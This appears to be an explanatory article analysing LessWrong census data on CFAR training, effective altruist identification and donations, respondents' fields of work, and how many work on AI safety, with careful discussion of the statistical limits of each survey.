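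CFAR workshops are a more definite kind of training than years of reading a forum, but the evidence on them is mostly self-reported. In 2024, 15 of the 19 people who had been to CFAR (79%) were at least somewhat comfortable with goal-factoring, a technique for working out what one wants from an activity and finding better ways to get it, compared with 87 of the 169 others (51%). This gap is probably not due to chance, but people should be expected to feel more comfortable with a technique after taking a class in it, and feeling comfortable doesn't show that they use it well. For Units of Exchange, the figures were 11 of 14 people who had been to a full workshop and 98 of 169 who had never been to CFAR, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

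Screwtape also reported a gap of about 30 points between CFAR workshop graduates and others in comfort with calibration, but this seems to be a copying error. The published breakdown lists 81 people without CFAR training as "not at all" comfortable with calibration, though only 51 respondents in total gave that answer, and it nearly matches the breakdown for goal-factoring. Subtracting the graduates from the totals shows that 12 of 14 graduates (86%) and 133 of 182 others (73%) were comfortable to some degree, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

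Comfort also says little about ability, and experience in the community made no clear difference to the 2023 calibration scores.

An experiment would be the best way to separate the effects of training from those of selection. If a workshop had more applicants than places, the organisers could choose at random who attended and test all the applicants a year later. Screwtape has said that paying random strangers to spend six years on LessWrong isn't realistic. An easier option is to track respondents from one census to the next using the form's identification key, which Screwtape has kept partly for this purpose. This would show whether individuals improve, though some would improve anyway as they got older, and the questions would have to change so that people couldn't remember the answers.

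In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, Screwtape argued that if there is a real art of rationality, some of it must be testable, and a chart should make the gap between newcomers and skilled rationalists obvious. The gap on the question about Jack and Anne comes closest to that standard. Screwtape planned to try conjunction and Dutch-book tests again in 2025, and was considering tests of brainstorming and of whether people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Screwtape also welcomed people with no interest in rationality, who would make a good control group.

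## How many respondents are effective altruists, and how much do they give?

Many effective altruists aim to give away a fixed share of their income, so analysts can compare what respondents call themselves with what they say they gave. Alexander first asked about effective altruism in the 2013 census.

| Survey | Options | Yes | "Sorta" | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 combined | Yes or no | 31.9% | – | 1,766 |
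| 2016 | Yes or no | 39.2% | – | 1,695 |
| 2023 | Yes, sorta or no | 28.2% | 34.7% | 542 |
| 2024 | Yes, sorta or no | 26.0% | 30.6% | 265 |
| Blog readers, 2025 | Yes, sorta or no | 11.9% | 33.5% | 5,530 |

(The first row leaves out people in 2014 who had taken an earlier survey.)

The share of respondents who count as effective altruists depends a lot on the wording of the question. In 2016, 39.2% identified as effective altruists, but only 18.4% said they took part in the effective altruism community. The two most recent censuses ask whether people consider themselves members of the community, which falls between those two questions. In 2023, Screwtape also asked people to rate how well several labels fitted them, from 1 to 7. "Effective altruist" averaged 4.0 and "rationalist" 5.4, and only 7% gave "effective altruist" the top score.

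The table leaves out the 2022 census, for which *2022 Survey Results* gives a figure of 71.2%. That year, people ticked the communities they belonged to on a list. Seventy-four ticked effective altruism, which is 71.2% of 104, so the percentage apparently covers only those who ticked at least one box. The 74 make up 39.8% of all 186 respondents. Some of them would have chosen "sorta" instead if they could.

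Respondents to the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2025 survey were less than half as likely as respondents to the 2024 census to call themselves effective altruists without qualification. But the blog's survey was much larger, so it still included more people who did, 656 compared with 69.

### Has the share fallen?

The share of census respondents who said yes fell by 2.2 points between 2023 and 2024, but the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so there may have been no real fall. If "sorta" counts too, the share fell from 62.9% to 56.6%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in eleven comparisons, and the mix of regulars and first-timers also changed between those years.

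The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 could have driven people away from effective altruism. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. But anyone who left in disgust had probably done so by December 2023, when the apparent decline starts. The 2022 census opened two months after the collapse, so none of the three recent censuses has a figure from before it.

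The last large census before FTX collapsed was in 2016, when respondents had to choose between yes and no. If about a third of those who said "sorta" in 2023 would have said yes when given only those two options, the 2023 share of yes answers would have been 39%, the same as in 2016. The censuses therefore don't show whether the movement lost members among LessWrong users because of the collapse.

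Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, is another measure of the movement's size. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that 25% more people engaged with the centre's programmes in 2025 than in 2024, and its title implies an earlier slump. That growth came after the 2024 census, and attending a conference is different from identifying as an effective altruist.

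### How much respondents give

The censuses also ask how many dollars people gave to charity over the past year.

| Survey | Mean | Median | Third quartile | People answering | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 combined | $1,071 | $50 | $400 | 1,599 | 71% |
| 2016 | $2,915 | $353 | – | 820 | 27% |
| 2022 | $4,879 | $100 | $3,300 | 115 | 62% |
| 2023 | $10,733 | $100 | $2,000 | 298 | 53% |
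| 2024 | $7,085 | $300 | $5,000 | 160 | 57% |

The 2016 figures probably leave out people who gave nothing. The most common answer that year was $100, while in every other row at least a quarter of people answered zero. Leaving out the zeros would make the 2016 median too high to compare with the others.

A few people gave most of the money. In 2024 the 160 donations totaled about $1.13 million. Half of the people gave $300 or less, and together they contributed at most 1% of the total. The 17 people who gave more than $15,000 each contributed at least 70%, because everyone else could have given at most about $332,000, based on the ranges Screwtape published.

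In 2023 one respondent may have given more than everyone else combined. If no answer was negative, the mean and standard deviation imply that the largest donation was between $1.3 million and $2 million, out of a total of $3.2 million. Without it, the mean would have been between $4,000 and $6,500. Nobody can check whether that donation was real or the answer was a joke or a typo.

The mean donation fell between 2023 and 2024 while the median tripled, but neither change is strong evidence that generosity changed. The mean fell because nobody in 2024 reported a donation as large as the largest in 2023. The higher median could easily be due to chance. At most a quarter of people gave more than $2,000 in 2023, and 29% gave more than $2,500 in 2024, a difference well within sampling error.

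People who skip the question are a bigger problem. In 2024, 238 people said whether they had ever donated blood, a question in the same part of the form, but only 160 said how much money they had given. At least 78 people therefore left the amount blank. Some will have valued their privacy or not known the figure, and others may have skipped the question because they had given nothing. If all 78 had given nothing, the median for the 238 would be at or close to zero. The same calculation for 2023 gives a median of exactly zero.

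### Do effective altruists give more?

In *Portrait of EAs I know*, the blogger su3su2u1 mocked effective altruists who had spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the best way to donate and had then given $200. Asked how many people this was based on, the blogger admitted it was "just a few", but added that the median donation among effective altruists in the LessWrong survey was zero. Someone who ran a student club for effective altruists was disgusted by the post and replied that many of the club's members were in debt and skipping meals.

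Alexander also cited age in his defence. He had been giving away 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, since he started a paid medical residency two years earlier, and he hoped to give several times as much once he qualified. He said that five years earlier he would have written enthusiastically about effective altruism and reported $0 in donations on the survey.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who publishes statistical analyses online, tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* (2015). Gwern combined the 2013 and 2014 surveys and dropped 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey, to avoid counting people twice. Of the remaining 2,253 people, 564 identified as effective altruists, 1,202 did not, and the rest gave no answer.

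The critic's figure was wrong. The median donation was $100 among effective altruists and $42.50 among the others. Gwern compared the groups with a rank test, which ranks everyone by how much they gave and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Enormous donations can't distort the result because only the order matters. If the two groups gave alike, a difference this large would turn up less than once in ten million tries. The typical gap was still small, at about $20.

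Gwern then used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Donations vary so widely that Gwern worked with their natural logarithms, so that each step up the scale multiplies the amount instead of adding to it. Leaving out a second question about effective altruism, which had almost no effect, the simplest version was

ln(1 + donation) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × ln(1 + income)

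where EA is 1 for effective altruists and 0 for everyone else. Adding 1.27 to a logarithm multiplies the original amount by about 3.6, so effective altruists gave roughly three and a half times as much as other people of the same age and income. The margin of error is wide, and the true factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 7.4. Only 347 people had answered every question this version needed, all of them first-timers from 2014. A more elaborate model using all 2,253 people put the factor at nearly six, with an even wider margin.

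The typical donation was also about 2.6 times as large for every ten additional years of age, and about a quarter larger for every doubling of income. According to the formula, a 25-year-old effective altruist earning $33,000 would typically give $134, and someone of the same age and income who wasn't an effective altruist would give $37. A 50-year-old outside the movement who earned $80,000 would give $529, about four times as much as the young effective altruist.

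This supports Alexander's point that donations grow with age. Gwern also suggested that effective altruists' median donation was low because they were young and poor. Respondents in general were young and poor, with a median age of 25 and about 40% of them students, but the analysis doesn't establish that effective altruists were younger or poorer than the others.

One reader objected to the "1 +" in the formula, which is there because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 makes the difference between $0 and $100 count as much as the difference between $100 and $10,000, so a group could seem much more generous mainly because more of its members gave a small amount. Another reader reran the analysis adding $100 instead of $1, and the estimated effect of being an effective altruist shrank.

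How much people give could also affect whether they call themselves effective altruists. One respondent was unsure whether to claim the label, then remembered giving nothing to charity that year and decided against it. If others did the same, the median donation among effective altruists would be higher because some people who gave nothing had excluded themselves from the group.

Gwern was unsure whether effective altruists would still give more than others in the long run, because the data included hardly any older effective altruists and the two groups' giving might converge with age. Gwern wrote that it's good if a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20, but that effective altruism hasn't achieved much if the same person would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway.

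The 2016 survey found a similar gap. Namespace's averages imply that effective altruists gave about $1,840 each and other respondents about $420, though large donors may have inflated both figures. In the same survey, 39.3% of respondents said effective altruism had caused them to make donations they wouldn't otherwise have made. Guilt doesn't seem to explain why effective altruists give more, since those who had felt moral anxiety about the movement gave $1,842 on average, compared with $1,838 for those who hadn't.

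A well-known target in effective altruism is to give 10% of income, but $134 is 0.4% of $33,000. Students can't reasonably be expected to meet the target, so people with jobs are a fairer test. Rethink Priorities' *Donations* analyzes 2020 EA Survey data on effective altruists who worked full time, weren't students and earned more than $10,000. Their median donation was 2.9% of income, and about 24% of them gave at least 10%.

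Large donors dominate the giving in that survey too. Its respondents reported an average donation of $9,510 and a median of $655 for 2016. People who were "earning to give", or choosing a well-paid career in order to donate more, gave 57.3% of the money.

### Where the money goes

Namespace also asked in 2016 how much people had given to particular charities. The number of donors in this table is the total amount donated divided by the average donation.

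| Recipient | Donors | Total | Median donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 254 | $483,935 | $300 |
| GiveDirectly | 108 | $154,410 | $450 |
| MIRI | 100 | $141,793 | $100 |
| CFAR | 40 | $127,101 | $150 |
| Animal rights charities | 76 | $83,130 | $154 |
| Charities fighting global warming | 53 | $13,012 | $100 |
| Wikipedia | 240 | $12,766 | $20 |
| Charities working against nuclear war | 6 | $491 | $75 |

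The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and GiveDirectly sends cash to people in extreme poverty. MIRI was the main AI risk organisation on the list. In response to a separate question, 85 people reported giving $169,301 to existential risk charities other than MIRI and CFAR. The Against Malaria Foundation received more than MIRI, CFAR and those other charities combined, even though the community is known for worrying about AI.

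Donations also didn't follow people's fears very closely. In the same survey, 271 people named AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity. Another 326 named nuclear war, but only six gave anything to prevent it. Someone who fears nuclear war may reasonably doubt that a charity can do much about it, and respondents in 2016 had far more well-studied charities to choose from in global health.

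A few donors affect the totals even more for the smaller organisations. At least $54,000 of the money for CFAR must have come from one person, judging by the spread of the donations. Namespace had listed "bug rights" charities as a joke, but four people reported giving them $1,083 in total.

Moral philosophy seems to have had more effect on where people gave than on whether they gave. In the 2012 survey, 61% of both consequentialists and other respondents had given something to charity in the past year. But 15.1% of the consequentialists had given to MIRI or CFAR, compared with 5.6% of the others.

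The recent censuses have no comparable list. In 2024 Screwtape asked only about Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Of 246 people, 44 (18%) had donated to it at some point, 13 of them a significant amount.

### LessWrong as a route into effective altruism

LessWrong brought many people into effective altruism in the movement's early years. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 255 of 813 people (31.4%) said they had first heard of it through LessWrong. The next most common answer was a friend, which 119 people gave.

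The survey's organisers looked for effective altruists where they knew how to find them, and warned that this was a convenience sample. If they reached LessWrong users more easily than others, the 31.4% figure is too high. But the movement was so small that even a biased sample gives a useful lower limit on the share LessWrong introduced. The organisers cited an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 effective altruists worldwide. If there were 2,000, LessWrong had introduced at least 13% of them, even if it had introduced nobody outside the sample.

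That estimate of the movement's size looks low compared with the LessWrong surveys, in which 564 different people called themselves effective altruists in 2013 and 2014. If the estimate were right, they would have made up 28% to 56% of the movement. More likely, many of them used the label loosely, or there were more effective altruists than anyone had counted.

Only 21 census respondents (4.0%) in 2023 and 13 (5.0%) in 2024 had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site. This route seems fairly new, because 20 of the 21 respondents in 2023 had been in the community for five years or less.

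## What work do respondents do, and how many work on AI safety?

More than half of census respondents work in or study some kind of computing. The table shows the largest fields in the three recent censuses.

| Field of work or study | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (practical, such as programming and IT) | 36.0% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Computers (AI) | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Computers (other academic) | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
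| Finance or economics | 6.2% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Engineering | 8.4% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| People answering | 178 | 526 | 267 |

Programming and IT come first every year, and the three computing categories together make up 56% to 59% of the answers. The other respondents are spread across many small categories. In 2024, business, law and medicine had seven people each, art had five, and philosophy and physics had four each.

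In 2014, 2.8% of respondents, or about 42 people, worked in AI. In 2024, 41 people chose AI, but they made up a larger share because the census had lost more than a thousand respondents from other fields. For turnout alone to explain the rise, the response rate of people in AI relative to everyone else would have to have grown about sixfold since 2014. That seems too large a change, and the AI industry grew a great deal over the decade, so part of the rise is probably real.

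The fall from 18.0% to 15.4% since the 2022 census is well within the margin of error, about 7 points. It is odder that the share didn't rise while companies were hiring so many people to work on AI. Screwtape suggested that AI work has probably started to become ordinary practical computing. A programmer who connects a company's software to a language model could reasonably choose either category.

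### Who employs them

A separate question asks what people currently do.

| Work status | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit work | 39.3% | 35.8% | 40.0% |
| Student | 20.3% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Unemployed | 3.8% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Non-profit work | 12.0% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-employed | 11.5% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Government work | 3.3% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Academic (teaching) | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
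| Independently wealthy | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The share of respondents in non-profit work nearly halved between the 2022 and 2023 censuses, a slightly larger drop than chance would normally produce. The 2022 census was barely advertised and reached keen users, who may be more likely to work for the community's own charities and research groups.

The unemployed share rose from 3.8% to 10.5% in two years, too large a change to be due to chance in who answered. In 2024, 29 respondents were unemployed and 27 worked for non-profits. These figures aren't comparable with official unemployment rates, which count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The published categories don't include parents at home or people taking a break between jobs, so some people in those groups may have chosen "unemployed".

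The share of respondents who work for non-profits is a poor estimate of the share who work on AI safety, because some safety researchers work for AI companies, universities or governments, and many non-profits have nothing to do with AI.

### Why "Computers (AI)" isn't a count of safety workers

The "Computers (AI)" category combines people with very different aims. It would include someone who trains models to be more capable, someone who tests whether those models deceive their users, and someone who builds a customer-service chatbot for a bank. It would also include a student on a machine-learning course, because the question covers study as well as work.

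The category also misses some people who work on AI safety. A lawyer drafting AI regulations might choose "Law", and someone who runs the office of a safety organisation might choose "Business".

"AI safety" is much broader than research on how to align AI systems. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) point out in *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the safety community does indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks and working on policy. They don't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

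The 2024 census came closer to counting people involved in safety by asking whether respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community: 62 people (23.8%) said yes, 75 (28.8%) said "sorta" and 123 (47.3%) said no. The 2023 form hadn't listed that community, but so many people wrote in "AI safety" that Screwtape, who had never thought of it as a community, was surprised.

Only 41 respondents gave AI as their main field, so at least 21 of the 62 members of the alignment community didn't. Some of them may have worked on AI policy, or been programmers who read alignment research in their spare time. The published totals don't show how many people gave both answers, and the number could be much smaller than 41. Anyone with the census spreadsheet could count them.

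Membership doesn't require a job in the field, so the 23.8% is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of respondents who worked on AI safety. Nearly everyone with a full-time safety job presumably said yes, but so did many people with other jobs. If a third of the members worked on safety (an invented figure), that would be 21 people, or 8% of those who answered. The share among all LessWrong users could be lower still, because people in alignment may be more likely than others to fill in the census.

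### Important problems and jobs

Another pair of questions comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who used to ask colleagues what the most important problem in their field was, and then why they weren't working on it. In the 2024 survey, people already working on the problem were asked to answer "I am" to the second question. About 45% of those who answered gave that response, which Screwtape called "way higher than I expected".

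Screwtape noticed many mentions of AI alignment among the problems people named, but the 45% covers every field. A doctor who treats cancer patients and thinks cancer is medicine's most important problem could also say "I am". People can describe the problem broadly enough to include their own work. Since both questions asked for written answers, people who were proud of their answers may also have been more likely to respond. The figure suggests that many respondents consider their work important, but we can't use it to work out how many are safety researchers.

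The census also asks whether people have found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community. In 2024, 22 people (8.2%) had done so once and 12 (4.5%) repeatedly, or 12.7% in total. Another 17 (6.3%) weren't sure or said the community was one of several factors. For comparison, 24 people (9.0%) had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through the community.

This is decent evidence that the community works as a professional network for some members, especially the 12 who had used it more than once. But the question covers a person's whole career and any kind of work, so a web developer who found a client at a meetup in 2013 would count. A single hire could also produce two positive answers, from the employer and the employee. People whose jobs came through the community have an extra reason to stay involved and fill in its surveys, so the share among all users is probably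 lower than 12.7%.

Asking respondents directly whether they are paid mainly to reduce risks from AI would be much more useful than any of these measures. The question could have separate options for technical research, policy and support work.

### Surveys of people who work on safety

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Virtually all of them responded to posts on LessWrong. Most were under 30, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

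AE Studio recruited respondents in a way that was very unlikely to reach researchers who never visit LessWrong, so the survey can't show how many alignment researchers use the forum. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the similarities between this group and census respondents, such as the large majority of men in both.

AE Studio's survey suggests that the census misses many alignment researchers who use LessWrong. AE Studio found about 125 of them through the forum, while only 62 respondents to that December's census, including non-researchers, said they were in the alignment community. AE Studio had offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, which may have helped it recruit them.

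It is less clear how strictly AE Studio defined "researcher". The donations Berg and colleagues list come to $3,720, enough for 93 people at $40 each, so perhaps a quarter of the sample weren't eligible or didn't choose a charity. Some respondents complained that the field has no clear standard for who counts as an alignment researcher.

The best evidence on what draws people into this kind of work comes from an older survey, which Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, ran in late 2020. It covered people who worked on or were interested in problems affecting the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's staff asked advisers to name promising people, invited 242 of them and paid each respondent $200. The form took most people two or three hours, but 217 (about 90%) completed it, so non-response is a much smaller problem than in the census.

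The Open Philanthropy survey has other biases. The advisers chose people they knew, and some advisers worked for organisations that respondents were rating. Open Philanthropy also knew who had written each answer, and many respondents might one day want a grant. The sample included people working on biosecurity and on building the effective altruism movement, so the results don't describe AI safety workers alone. Respondents also had more academic training than those in the census. According to Open Philanthropy, 39% had or were studying for a doctorate, while 8.8% of people in the 2024 census had a PhD.

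### How much credit LessWrong gets

Open Philanthropy's respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and places for discussion by how much each had helped or hindered them in doing good. Staff turned the ratings into points, with negative points for harm. If someone said LessWrong had both slightly hindered them (−1) and helped them (+3), it would get the average, 1 point.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the influences that scored well no matter how staff calculated the scores, including the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI were in a "second tier" because they did very well on some measures and worse on others.

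No influence received more than 10% of the points, so Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong together received at most 20%. The split between the two is a little artificial, because someone who read the Sequences on LessWrong could have credited either Yudkowsky or the site.

The points also compare only the 34 influences on the list. Before seeing the list, respondents named up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy judged that only about half of the 867 answers were clearly connected with effective altruism or related ideas. The others included supportive families and a naturally open mind.

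Respondents first encountered these ideas in similarly varied ways. Friends, partners and relatives were the most common source, and 79 of the 217 introductions (36%) involved someone the respondent knew. LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* each introduced a somewhat larger share of people than in that year's much broader survey of effective altruists. According to Open Philanthropy, school and university classes accounted for only 4%, and Alexander's blog accounted for less. The blog may still have introduced people indirectly by leading them to LessWrong.

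Rationalist influences also tended to get more negative ratings than the others, even when their overall effect was positive. The survey probably understates this harm, because someone who found LessWrong so unpleasant that they gave up on AI safety wouldn't have been on the advisers' lists. Rose warned that the data was mostly success stories.

The results are also dated, because most of the influences they record took effect between 2015 and 2018. Many users had left LessWrong for other blogs and sites by the start of that period, so the forum may have had more influence before or since. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Unless the field shrank between 2020 and 2022, at least 700 of those positions, nearly two thirds, didn't exist when Open Philanthropy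 ran its survey.

### Safety workers who read LessWrong, and readers who work on safety

Most safety researchers could easily be LessWrong readers even if only a small fraction of LessWrong readers work on safety. *2022 Survey Results* calls mixing up these two proportions the confusion of the inverse. Screwtape illustrated the difference on another occasion with a school chess club, whose members are all pupils at the school even though most pupils aren't in the club.

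The two shares are connected by a simple formula:

share of readers who work on safety = share of safety workers who read × (number of safety workers / number of readers)

If 80% (an invented figure) of AI safety workers read LessWrong, that would be 880 people, using McAleese's estimate of 1,100 workers. The table shows what share of all readers they would be for different readership sizes, which are also invented.

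| Regular readers of LessWrong | Share who work on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44% |
| 5,000 | 18% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% |
| 50,000 | 1.8% |

AI safety workers are probably a minority of the forum's regular readers. They would be a majority only if it had fewer than 1,760 regular readers, which is hard to believe because its 2013 census alone drew 1,636 responses.

Most of the rationalists who answered Alexander's 2025 blog survey probably don't work on AI safety. In that survey, 3,096 respondents said they identified, at least "sorta", as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist. Even if all 1,100 AI safety workers in McAleese's estimate had been among them, they would have made up only 36% of the group. The estimate converts part-time work into full-time jobs, so the number of people could be somewhat higher, but safety workers could be a majority only if there were over 1,500 of them.

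None of these surveys measures the proportion of safety workers who read LessWrong. AE Studio recruited through the forum, and Open Philanthropy asked how much LessWrong had helped people, not whether they still read it. A fair test would start from staff lists at safety organisations, as Bensinger's 2021 survey of risk estimates did, and ask each person how often they visit the forum.
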